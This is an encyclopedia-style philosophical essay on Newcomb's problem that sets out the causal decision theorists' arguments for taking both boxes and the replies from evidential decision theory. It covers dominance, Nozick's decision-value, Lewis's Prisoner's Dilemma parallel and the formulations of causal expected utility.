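# The causal decision theorists' case for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem

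## Newcomb's problem and the two rules that conflict in it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose given their beliefs and desires. Someone must decide whether to take one box or two after a reliable predictor has stocked the boxes based on a forecast of that decision. Philosophers have argued about the problem since 1969 because two rules of rational choice that usually agree give opposite answers here.

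Most people who recommend taking both boxes are causal decision theorists. They hold that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, and they calculate that utility from what the act would cause. Their main opponents, evidential decision theorists, calculate it from the probability of each outcome given the act. The two methods give the same answer in most everyday decisions, so it takes an unusual case to show the difference.

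### The boxes and the predictor

You have two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that you would one-box. The four possible payoffs are these:

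| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

You know all of this, and the predictor knows that you know it. Tossing a coin doesn't help. In the version in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a predictor who expects you to choose at random also leaves the opaque box empty.

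William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it in 1963 from a mutual friend, the Princeton professor Martin David Kruskal, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about the problem in his doctoral dissertation and then introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner presented it to a much larger public in his mathematical games column in July 1973. So many readers wrote in that Gardner asked Nozick to go through the letters, and Nozick's response filled most of the 1974 column.

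### The evidential calculation

The argument for one-boxing uses four terms. Your *credence* in a proposition is your degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. A *state* is a way things might be that, together with an act, fixes the outcome. The column headings in the table above are states. The *conditional probability* of a state given an act, written P(S | A), is your credence in the state supposing that you do the act. It equals your credence that both are true divided by your credence in the act. An act's *expected utility* is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

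Nozick said only that you have enormous confidence in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, put a figure of 90% on it. Suppose, then, that the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever act you choose, and that every dollar is worth as much to you as every other. Your credence that the million is in the box is 0.9 given that you one-box and 0.1 given that you two-box. With V for expected utility calculated in this evidential way:

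V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing is worth $799,000 more than two-boxing, and it would still be worth more with a far less accurate predictor. If p is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. The two are equal, at $500,500 each, when p = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005. One-boxing is worth more at any accuracy above 50.05%. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out the same cutoff and saw no further problem.

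One-boxing has the higher V whenever your credence in the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The threshold is this low because the big prize is a thousand times the small one. An acquaintance who guesses your choices slightly better than chance is therefore enough to create the conflict, which answers the common objection that nobody could predict a human decision with near certainty.

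The words "whichever act you choose" are doing some work, however. Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975, as Schmidtz and Wright note, that "right 90% of the time" can also mean that nine in ten of the people forecast to one-box do so, and this is a different claim. Imagine 1,000 players. The predictor expects 100 of them to one-box, and 90 do; the predictor expects the other 900 to two-box, and 810 do. Nine forecasts in ten are right in both groups. Yet 180 people one-boxed and only 90 of them found the million, so a one-boxer's chance was 50%. (One-boxing still has the higher V with these numbers, by about $500,000 to $13,000.)

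William Riker, a political scientist, suggested in a letter to the magazine that one-boxers and two-boxers might disagree simply because they value money differently. Such a difference would move the cutoff. But Nozick answered that it should also show up in ordinary gambles with known odds, and people who disagree about Newcomb's problem need not disagree about those.

### Dominance

In each column of the payoff table, two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing. If the million is in the opaque box, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. One act *dominates* another if it gives a better outcome in every state. Under the rule of dominance, you should choose the dominant act. You can apply this rule without knowing how good the predictor is or averaging any payoffs.

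Many of the letter writers took two-boxing for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this view was too simple. People who accept the dominance argument expect to find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000, but they still think it best to take both boxes.

Dominance reasoning can certainly go wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student wondering whether to study for an exam. If I am going to pass, the student reasons, studying is wasted effort; if I am going to fail, it is wasted effort too; so I should not study. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts numbers on a case like this:

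| | Pass | Fail | Credence in passing given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 | 0.9 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | 0.2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, but studying has the higher expected utility. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. The student overlooks that studying makes a pass more likely. A one-boxer can say that two-boxers make the same mistake, since the million is far more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

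The dominance also disappears if the columns of the Newcomb table are relabeled "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 in the left column and nothing in the right, while two-boxing pays $1,000 in the left and $1,001,000 in the right, so neither act dominates. Your credence in each column is also now the same whichever act you choose, 0.9 for the left and 0.1 for the right, which seems to be what the student's table lacked. Both Newcomb tables describe the situation accurately, so anyone who relies on dominance needs a reason to use the original columns. Nozick's reason was that your choice has no influence over what the box already holds.

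### Why the problem troubled Jeffrey's theory

When Nozick's paper came out, most philosophers knew the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey had set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a book by the philosopher Ellery Eells. An earlier framework, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, gave each column of a decision table a single probability. Jeffrey let the probability of a column differ from row to row, by making it conditional on the act:

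V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × value of (A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × value of (A and S₂) + …

The sum runs over all the states. This formula gives the $900,000 and the $101,000, and it is attractive for two reasons. It implies that the student should study. It also gives the same answer however one draws the table, so nobody has to argue about which columns are the proper ones. For example, the columns "right" and "wrong" again yield $900,000 and $101,000.

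The formula also doesn't mention causes. Schwarz lists this among the advantages of the evidential approach, since philosophers have never settled what causation is, whereas conditional probability has a one-line definition. Jeffrey treated an act as a proposition that the agent can make true, and ranked it on the same scale as any other proposition, including ones about tomorrow's weather. An act's V measures how much you would welcome the news that you are going to do it. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes a passage from Jeffrey's 1965 book in which he sees no practical difference between an agent's preferring one act to another "as a news item or as an act, for he makes the news".

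A conditional probability can be high because the act helps to produce the state, or because the act is a symptom of something that produced the state earlier. In the exam case, 0.9 and 0.2 differ because studying works, while in Newcomb's problem, 0.9 and 0.1 differ because the predictor picked up signs of your choice before you made it. Jeffrey's formula does not distinguish the two cases, so it treats one-boxing as though it were a way of getting the million into the box. A one-boxer may reply that the difference ought not to matter to someone who wants money. But the difference is a problem for defenders of Jeffrey's theory who think it does matter, including Jeffrey himself.

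The *Preface to this edition* says that Jeffrey thought causal decision theory gave the right answer. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, likewise reports that Jeffrey became convinced by Newcomb's problem and others like it that the best choice is not always the one with the highest V. Jeffrey tried to repair his own theory, while keeping its framework, by requiring a choice to be *ratifiable*, which means roughly that it still looks best if you suppose you have chosen it.

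Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* argues that Newcomb problems are ill posed as decision problems because they supply too many probabilities. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 in the million given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, and also a credence of 0.9 that you will one-box given that the million is there. By the laws of probability, your credence that you will one-box must then be exactly 0.5, yet deliberating means moving that credence towards 0 or 1. The arithmetic is right, but I doubt that it shows the problem is ill posed. The calculation above used only the probability of each prediction given each act. If those probabilities stay fixed, the probability of each act given each prediction can change as you make up your mind, and the expected values of $900,000 and $101,000 don't change.

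### How opinion divides

In the 1969 paper Nozick remarked that people "divide almost evenly" over the problem, but the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* did not. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Another 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended cheating, and four said the predictor could not exist. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports 483 one-boxers among 652 respondents (74%), but Gardner's column gives only the count of 148 and mentions "more than 650 pages of letters", so the smaller tally is safer to rely on.

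These people had read both arguments in a magazine and felt strongly enough to write in, and some chose for reasons a decision theorist would not recognise. Isaac Asimov, for example, would have taken both boxes "without hesitation" to show his support for free will.

For a long time, most non-philosophers in experiments also took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes a 1979 study in which 17 of 19 participants one-boxed, and a 1992 study by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 26 of 40 did. Most participants in the paper's own first study also one-boxed, but most in its second study two-boxed. The researchers attribute the reversal to the second study's design, which did more to rule out the idea that a choice could affect a prediction already made. If they are right, some of the earlier one-boxers were answering a different question, in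 which taking one box helps to bring about the million. That would not explain the philosophers who one-box, since most of them accept that the contents of the box can no longer change.

In the most recent large poll of philosophers, two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by about five to four. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* describes the poll as covering 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. On Newcomb's problem, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 39.0% accepting or leaning towards two boxes, 31.2% accepting or leaning towards one, and 30.8% giving some other answer. Those percentages exclude the 714 respondents, 40% of the total, who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

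## The dominance argument for taking both boxes

A student can also use dominance to argue against studying for an exam, since whether he passes or fails, he would rather not have studied. Anyone who takes both boxes because two-boxing dominates has to explain why this reasoning is good in Newcomb's problem but bad in the student's case.

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, adapt an example from the philosopher James Joyce. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist threatens to smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. She has excellent reason to trust him to do as he says. A new windshield costs $1,000.

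| | Windshield unbroken | Windshield broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| Don't pay | $0 | −$1,000 |

She should of course pay, even though not paying is $10 better in both columns. Comparing her options within a column assumes that the windshield's condition is the same whether or not she pays, but her choice affects it. One-boxers and two-boxers agree about this, so nobody in the debate defends dominance without some restriction.

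### Influence and evidence

Dominance could be restricted to cases where the probability of each state is the same whichever act you choose. This gives the right answer for the moviegoer and the student. It also blocks the argument for two-boxing, since the million is more probable given one-boxing. Many of the people who wrote to Gardner proposed this restriction. Nozick had already formulated it in his 1969 paper, but rejected it there because of cases like the following.

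A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and any child of S will die of it too. T did not carry the gene for the disease, which also produces a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he will die young. But he reasons that choosing graduate school would make it likely that S was his father, so he decides to play baseball.

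Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father was but can't change that, so by playing baseball he gives up the career he prefers for nothing. Nozick concluded that dominance is a good guide whenever the acts have no influence on the states, even if the acts are evidence about the states. In today's terms, one act *causally dominates* another if it gives a better outcome in every state and the agent knows that the acts have no influence on which state obtains. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, but not paying the extortionist doesn't causally dominate paying, because paying protects the windshield.

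Nozick admitted a flaw in the example in a footnote to the 1969 paper. If the gene makes people want to be scholars, the man has his evidence about his father as soon as he notices what he wants. Choosing baseball despite that preference tells him nothing more, so an evidential decision theorist can also advise him to go to graduate school. The example separates the two theories only if the tendency shows up solely in the final decision, and Nozick was not sure how to fill in the details. Newcomb's problem avoids this flaw because the predictor forecasts the decision itself.

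Nozick also warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by comparing it to an easy one, since whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Someone who offers a parallel must explain why the hard case is less clear. Nozick suggested that Newcomb's problem is less clear because the predictor's belief about your act helps explain what the box holds. This can make you feel that your act affects the contents, even if you are sure that it doesn't.

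### The onlooker

One of Gardner's correspondents, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, doubted that the box must already be either full or empty. He suggested that, like an electron in the two-slit experiment, it might be in neither state until somebody looks. Nozick replied by imagining that the far side of the box is transparent and that someone stares into it for a week before you choose. This doesn't seem to change the decision significantly, and there is now plainly a fact about what the box holds.

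A second argument for two-boxing supposes that the onlooker wishes you well. If they see a million dollars in the box, they hope you will take both boxes, and if they see an empty box, they hope so even more. You can't hear their advice, but you know what it would be. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a version in which the adviser is you. If you knew what was in the box, you would take both whatever it held, and it seems reasonable to defer to a better-informed version of yourself.

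A one-boxer can reply that you learn a great deal about the money from your choice, while an onlooker who has already seen it learns nothing. This is true, but the one-boxer still turns down advice that every informed friend would give. Schmidtz and Wright make the same point with a different example. You are walking out of the door with the unopened box under your arm when someone runs up waving a thousand-dollar bill. Both authors consider it uncontroversial that you should take the bill.

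### Nozick's later view

Nozick favored taking both boxes in his 1969 paper, though his view was not very settled. He opened the paper by admitting that he was not satisfied with his attempts to work through the problem, and he hoped that publishing it would lead someone else to solve it.

More than twenty years later, Nozick (1991) was less sure that a single principle could be right. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, he varied the amount in the transparent box. If you follow dominance, you should take both boxes even when the transparent one holds only a dollar, or one cent. If you follow the evidential calculation and the predictor is 99% accurate, you should take only the opaque box even when the transparent one holds $979,000. Nozick thought that few people would be comfortable with either choice, and inferred that nobody has complete confidence in the argument they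 follow in the original problem.

His proposal was to give weight to both. With V for evidential expected utility, as before, and U for the causal decision theorist's expected utility, the *decision-value* of an act A is

DV(A) = W꜀ × U(A) + Wₑ × V(A)

where W꜀ and Wₑ are the weights that a person gives to causal and evidential reasons. You should choose the act with the highest decision-value. The weights are more than a hedge against error, because Nozick held that both kinds of reason are legitimate. He even gave evidential reasons some weight in the disease case, which in 1969 he had thought absurd.

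Nozick offered no theory of how large the weights should be, though the choice in Newcomb's problem depends heavily on them. With a 99% accurate predictor, V is $979,000 higher for one-boxing, while U is only $1,000 higher for two-boxing. If the weights add up to 1, one-boxing wins whenever Wₑ is above 1/980, or about 0.001. Even someone who gives 99% of the weight to causal reasons should take one box, because the weighted advantage is $9,790 for one-boxing and $990 for two-boxing. A two-boxer who accepts the compromise must therefore give evidential reasons almost no weight or switch to one-boxing.

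### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Many people distrust Newcomb's problem because it is far-fetched. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) replied that the familiar Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. Two people who can't communicate must each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

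In Lewis's version, you and another prisoner are each offered $1,000, and each of you gets $1 million if and only if the other turns down the $1,000. Your possible winnings are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the other prisoner's choice replaces the prediction. Lewis argued that this substitution makes no difference. The prediction doesn't have to come before your choice if you can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on a process that could be used to make one. One such process is to put a replica of you in the same situation and watch what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person, such as the other prisoner.

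Lewis showed that even a partner who is a poor replica of you is often enough to make the two theories disagree. If r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one, they disagree whenever your confidence that your partner will decide as you do is greater than (1 + r)/2. With prizes of a thousand and a million, as in Newcomb's problem, that threshold is 50.05%. Lewis concluded that Prisoner's Dilemmas, which are "deplorably common in real life", are the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems we have. That may be too quick, since everyday stakes are seldom as lopsided as a thousand against a million. If the small prize is worth half the large one, you would need to be more than 75% confident that your partner will decide as you do, and Lewis noted that when r is high enough the conflict disappears.

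Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand however alike the two prisoners are. Anyone who agrees with him about the prisoners but takes one box in Newcomb's problem has some explaining to do. The comparison can also be run the other way, however. Lewis cites the philosopher Lawrence Davis, who held that sufficiently similar prisoners should cooperate, and someone who finds that plausible has a new reason to one-box. (Repeated games are different. As Schmidtz and Wright point out, cooperating in one round can cause your partner to cooperate in the next, and then even a causal decision theorist has a reason to do it.)

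### Can you know that your choice has no influence?

Spencer and Wells set out the standard argument for two-boxing like this:

1. If one act causally dominates another, it is not rational to choose the other.
2. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing.
3. Therefore, in Newcomb's problem, you are rationally required to take both boxes.

The claim about Newcomb's problem follows from the payoffs, as long as you know that your choice has no influence on the opaque box. Some of Gardner's correspondents thought that a good enough predictor would be evidence of causes working backwards in time. Newcomb had a variation meant to embarrass them, in which the predictor leaves a slip of paper in the box naming a whole number, and you get the million only if the number is prime. The objection is that your choice can't make a number prime. Nozick saw that a believer in backward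 causation can accept this and say that your choice affects which number the predictor wrote down.

Schmidtz and Wright think that doubts of this kind explain much of the disagreement. You have no influence by stipulation, but a player with a million dollars at stake may not quite believe that, especially if the box is on a stage and the predictor also works as a magician. Even a slight doubt can justify one-boxing. If the predictor is 90% accurate and your choice does have influence, the evidential figures are correct and one-boxing is worth $799,000 more than two-boxing. If your choice has no influence, one-boxing costs you $1,000. You should therefore one-box if your credence in having influence is above 1/800.

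A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because a player with such doubts is trying to bring about a good result. These doubts are also another possible explanation of why Nozick's two-boxers switch when the transparent box holds only a dollar. With so little to lose, a credence of one in 800,000 is enough to justify switching. The two-boxers may be less than certain about the setup and still give no weight to evidential reasons.

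### The Semi-Frustrater

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they reject the principle that it is never rational to choose a causally dominated act. In one of their counterexamples, a firefighter has no time to work out which of three doors is best, so she may rationally pick a fairly good one even if, unknown to her, another causally dominates it. That case depends on her not having thought things through, but their more important example involves an agent who reasons perfectly.

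You can press a white button or a black button, with either hand, and you receive whatever is in the box of the same colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor called the Semi-Frustrater put the $100 in the black box if it predicted that you would press white, and in the white box if it predicted that you would press black. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand. But the Semi-Frustrater has scanned only half of your brain, and it predicts right-handed presses with 90% accuracy and left-handed presses with only 50%.

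| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Whichever button you press, using your right hand pays $5 more in both columns, and you know that you can't affect what the boxes hold. Each right-handed press therefore causally dominates the left-handed press of the same button. Yet right-handers do badly:

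Right hand: 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $105 = $15

Left hand: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $100 = $50

Spencer and Wells think that you are rationally required to use your left hand. They know this is a radical claim, since game theory textbooks treat the ban on strictly dominated strategies as basic.

A more orthodox two-boxer can insist that you should use your right hand. If you are about to press white with your left hand, switching hands would add $5 and leave the boxes as they are, and two-boxers argue for the extra $1,000 in the same way. I find it hard to share the intuition about the left hand without feeling some of the pull of one-boxing. Spencer and Wells need a relevant difference between this case and Newcomb's problem. They point out that the room contains the same $105 for everyone, while one-boxers choose in rooms that contain more money than two-boxers' rooms, but they put more weight on a difference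 in what the agent can know.

### The Objective Argument

The *actual value* of an act is the value of the outcome that would result from it, whether or not the agent knows what that outcome is. Often you can't use actual value as a guide. Suppose there are three closed boxes. You know that the middle one holds $9 and that one of the other two holds $10 and the other is empty, but you don't know which. Taking the $10 box has the highest actual value, but the sensible choice is the middle box. Spencer and Wells say that you *objectively* ought to take the $10 box and *rationally* ought to take the $9 box.

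They argue that when actual value can guide you, it would be irrational to go against it. This gives them what they call the Objective Argument:

1. If you can know that an act has the highest actual value, and could still know this on the supposition that you choose it, you are rationally required to choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, you can know this about two-boxing, and could still know it on the supposition that you two-box.
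3. Therefore, you are rationally required to take both boxes.

You don't know whether two-boxing will pay $1,000 or $1,001,000, but you know it will pay $1,000 more than one-boxing would have. If you suppose that you two-box, the opaque box is likely to be empty, but two-boxing would still pay $1,000 more.

In the Semi-Frustrater case, the act with the highest actual value is a right-handed press of the button that leads to the money. If you expect to press white with your right hand, the money is probably in the black box, so pressing black with your right hand looks best. But if you expect to do that, the money is probably in the white box. No act looks best once you suppose you have chosen it, so the principle doesn't apply, and you are free to use your left hand.

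Someone who could see inside the opaque box would tell you to take both boxes whatever it contained, so you can follow their advice without hearing it. But someone who could see inside the Semi-Frustrater's boxes would tell you to press the white button with your right hand in one case and the black button with your right hand in the other, and you don't know which case you are in.

### Ahmed's objections

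The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a committed one-boxer, suggested to Spencer and Wells that actual value is the wrong standard for what you objectively ought to do. An act's actual value is what you would expect from it if you knew every fact that your choice doesn't *influence*. Ahmed's alternative, which Spencer and Wells call *e-actual value*, is what you would expect if you knew every fact that your choice gives you no *evidence* about. Your choice does give you evidence about the contents of the opaque box, so one-boxing has the higher e-actual value.

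Spencer and Wells reply with a case in which another predictor tries to frustrate you. You can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expected you to take one of the boxes, the other holds $100, and if the predictor expected you to take the envelope, each box holds $50. Suppose the $100 is in box A. It seems clear that you objectively ought to take box A, although you may have no way of knowing it. By Ahmed's standard you objectively ought to take the envelope, because your choice is evidence about what the boxes hold, and this does sound wrong. But a one-boxer could agree that box A is the best choice for someone who knows what the boxes hold, and deny that this kind of "ought" has any authority over someone who must choose without knowing. Spencer and Wells think this reply gives up common ground between the two sides.

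Ahmed has also described a bet that threatens causal dominance more directly. In Kment's version, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and the payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws, rules out your raising it:

| | Raising it is ruled out | Raising it is not ruled out |
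|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising your arm is $9 better in each column, and you can't influence what happened yesterday or the laws of nature. So raising it causally dominates keeping it down. But if you raise your arm, then nothing ruled that out, and you lose $1. If you keep it down, then raising it was ruled out, and you win $1. Ahmed and Kment both think it's obvious that you should keep it down.

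The Objective Argument has the same problem. If counterfactuals hold the past fixed, you can know that raising your arm has the higher actual value, and still know this on the supposition that you raise it. Spencer and Wells's principle would then require you to choose a certain loss over a certain gain.

A two-boxer could respond by restricting dominance to tables in which, as far as the agent knows, every combination of act and state is possible. This would exclude the arm bet, where two of the four payoffs can't occur, but not Newcomb's problem, where all four can because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Kment proposes mixing evidential and causal decision theory. The agent calculates evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond the agent's influence determine the act, calculates causally on the assumption that such facts don't, and averages the results according to how likely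 each assumption seems to the agent. On this view, a two-boxer who became convinced of determinism might have to reconsider.

If the predictor is never wrong, only two payoffs are possible. Schmidtz and Wright report that even Nozick found one-boxing compelling in this case, but they disagree with him. They can imagine a predictor never being wrong, without your choice having any influence, only if the predictor has no million to give and the person who hands over the box tells every player so. Everyone then takes the thousand dollars, as predicted.

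## Expected utility based on what an act would cause

Dominance settles a decision only when one act is better in every state, and usually none is. Insuring your house, for example, leaves you better off if the house burns down and worse off if it doesn't. You have to weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, and Jeffrey's way of doing so favors one-boxing. Two-boxers therefore needed their own definition of expected utility, one that agreed with dominance in Newcomb's problem and still implied that the student should study.

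In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested a way to calculate expected utility based on what an act would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978. The letters V and U for the two kinds of expected utility come from their paper.

### The two formulas

Stalnaker's suggestion was to replace conditional probabilities with the probabilities of *counterfactuals*, which are conditionals about what would happen if an act were done. "If I were to do A, outcome O would result" is written A □→ O. The two kinds of expected utility are then:

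V(A) = P(O₁ | A) × value of O₁ + P(O₂ | A) × value of O₂ + …

U(A) = P(A □→ O₁) × value of O₁ + P(A □→ O₂) × value of O₂ + …

Gibbard and Harper read these counterfactuals so that they hold the past fixed. If the million is in the opaque box, it would be there whichever act you chose. Let m be your credence that it is there. Then m is your credence that one-boxing would get you $1,000,000, and also your credence that two-boxing would get you $1,001,000:

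U(one box) = m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × $0 = $1,000,000m

U(two boxes) = m × $1,001,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000 = $1,000,000m + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever m is. The predictor's accuracy can affect m but not this difference, so causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes even if the predictor is never wrong.

The earlier evidential figure of $900,000 is the U of one-boxing when m is 0.9, and the figure of $101,000 is the U of two-boxing when m is 0.1. An evidential theorist thus evaluates one-boxing on the assumption that the million is probably there and two-boxing on the assumption that it probably isn't, whereas a causal theorist uses the same m for both acts.

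The student should still study. Studying makes a pass more likely, so the student's credence is 0.9 in "if I studied, I would pass" and 0.2 in "if I didn't study, I would pass". U therefore equals V for both acts.

### Chancy outcomes

Gibbard and Harper's formula works if there is always a fact about which outcome an act would lead to, but Lewis doubted that there always is. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose $99 or $100, so you should refuse. But suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both untrue, and you should give each a credence of zero, so the U of taking the bet is zero, the same as for refusing it.

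Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by separating what you can influence from what you can't. Let each K be a full description of the relevant factors outside your influence, and each C a description of the consequences that you may influence. With Σ for a sum over all the possibilities, Skyrms's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the *K-expectation*, is:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) × value of (Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A)

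You first work out how good the act would be on each hypothesis about the factors you can't influence. Then you average those values, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. In the coin case, the relevant K includes the fact that the coin is fair, so taking the bet is worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50.

Lewis's version, from 1981, is shorter. A *dependency hypothesis* is a full account of how the things you care about depend causally on your present acts. If each K is now a dependency hypothesis,

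U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × value of (A & Kᵢ)

Jeffrey's formula for the same partition is Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | A) × value of (A & Kᵢ). It differs from Lewis's only in making the probability of each K conditional on the act. Lewis uses the unconditional probability P(Kᵢ) because your act has no influence on which dependency hypothesis is true.

In his 1981 paper, Lewis suggested that causal decision theorists share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis and formulation. Gallow's proofs largely support this. For instance, Lewis's formula gives the same numbers as Gibbard and Harper's if every act would lead to some definite outcome. Skyrms wanted to avoid counterfactuals because they are ambiguous, but he accepted the other formulas once he had defined their counterfactuals in terms of chance.

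Armendt wrote in 1986 that the four versions of causal decision theory then available were alike in spirit but differed in philosophically significant ways. Listwa objects in *The faulty signal problem* (2018) that Lewis still conditionalizes on the act when calculating the value of A & K, and so still treats the agent as someone who produces evidence. Listwa prefers a version by Howard Sobel that uses a different way of supposing that an act is done. All the versions favor two-boxing, however.

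### Joyce on supposing an act

Like Sobel's, James Joyce's 1999 version uses a method called *imaging*. Suppose you are as likely to one-box as to two-box, and the predictor is 90% accurate either way. The top row of this table shows how your credence is then spread over four kinds of possible world. The other two rows show what happens when you suppose that you one-box.

| | One-box, million | One-box, empty | Two-box, million | Two-box, empty |
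|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before supposing anything | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditionalizing on one-boxing | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaging on one-boxing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

To conditionalize on one-boxing, you discard the worlds where you two-box and scale up your credences in the rest until they add up to 1. To image on one-boxing, you instead move the credence in each two-boxing world to the nearest world where you one-box, which is the one where the box has the same contents. The 0.05 in the third column moves to the first, and the 0.45 in the fourth moves to the second. Your credence in the million stays at 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000. Imaging on two-boxing gives $501,000.

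Conditionalizing is the right way to revise your beliefs if you *learn* that you have one-boxed. Joyce thought that to evaluate an act, you should instead ask "what would happen were it to be done".

We can also describe this kind of supposition as an *intervention*. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents Newcomb's problem as a diagram in which arrows stand for causal influence. Your disposition to one-box or two-box influences both your act and the prediction, so your act is normally evidence about the prediction. A causal theorist supposes that something outside the diagram sets the act, which cuts the arrow from the disposition to the act. The act is then no longer evidence about anything earlier.

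Joyce also proved a *representation theorem*, which shows that if your preferences satisfy certain conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever you prefer A to B and B to C, then they can be represented as maximizing expected utility for some assignment of probabilities and values. Jeffrey's theory has had such a theorem since 1965, and Armendt supplied one for causal decision theory in the 1980s. Joyce's covers both theories. It yields V if the probabilities in the formula come from conditionalizing and U if they come from causal supposition. The theorem therefore doesn't settle which theory to accept, but it does answer the worry that causal decision theory lacks the mathematical foundations of its rival.

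### Backtracking counterfactuals

Terry Horgan, who defended one-boxing in 1981, pointed out that the counterfactuals have another reading. You could say, "If I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there." This reading is called *backtracking*, because it lets the past vary with the act. On it, your credence that one-boxing would get you the million is 0.9, and your credence that two-boxing would get you $1,001,000 is 0.1. Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so you should one-box.

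People do use backtracking counterfactuals. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep and got up at eight. It seems true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed two hours earlier. But the paper doesn't rest its case on ordinary English, and it allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they want.

Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that anyone drawn to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory than it looks or stop using counterfactuals to explain causal decision theory. Stipulating what the counterfactuals mean seems to be a reasonable way to avoid this choice. Skyrms, for example, defines his counterfactuals as holding fixed everything outside the agent's influence, whether or not English speakers use them that way.

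We can stipulate what U is, but Horgan can still ask why you should maximize it. If the answer is that you should ignore whatever your act can't influence, that repeats the reasoning of the dominance argument, which one-boxers already know.

### Managing the news

Lewis objected that the evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Learning that you are going to one-box would be very welcome news, because it would indicate that the million is there. But if you one-box to get that news, you give up $1,000 for a sign of something you can't bring about.

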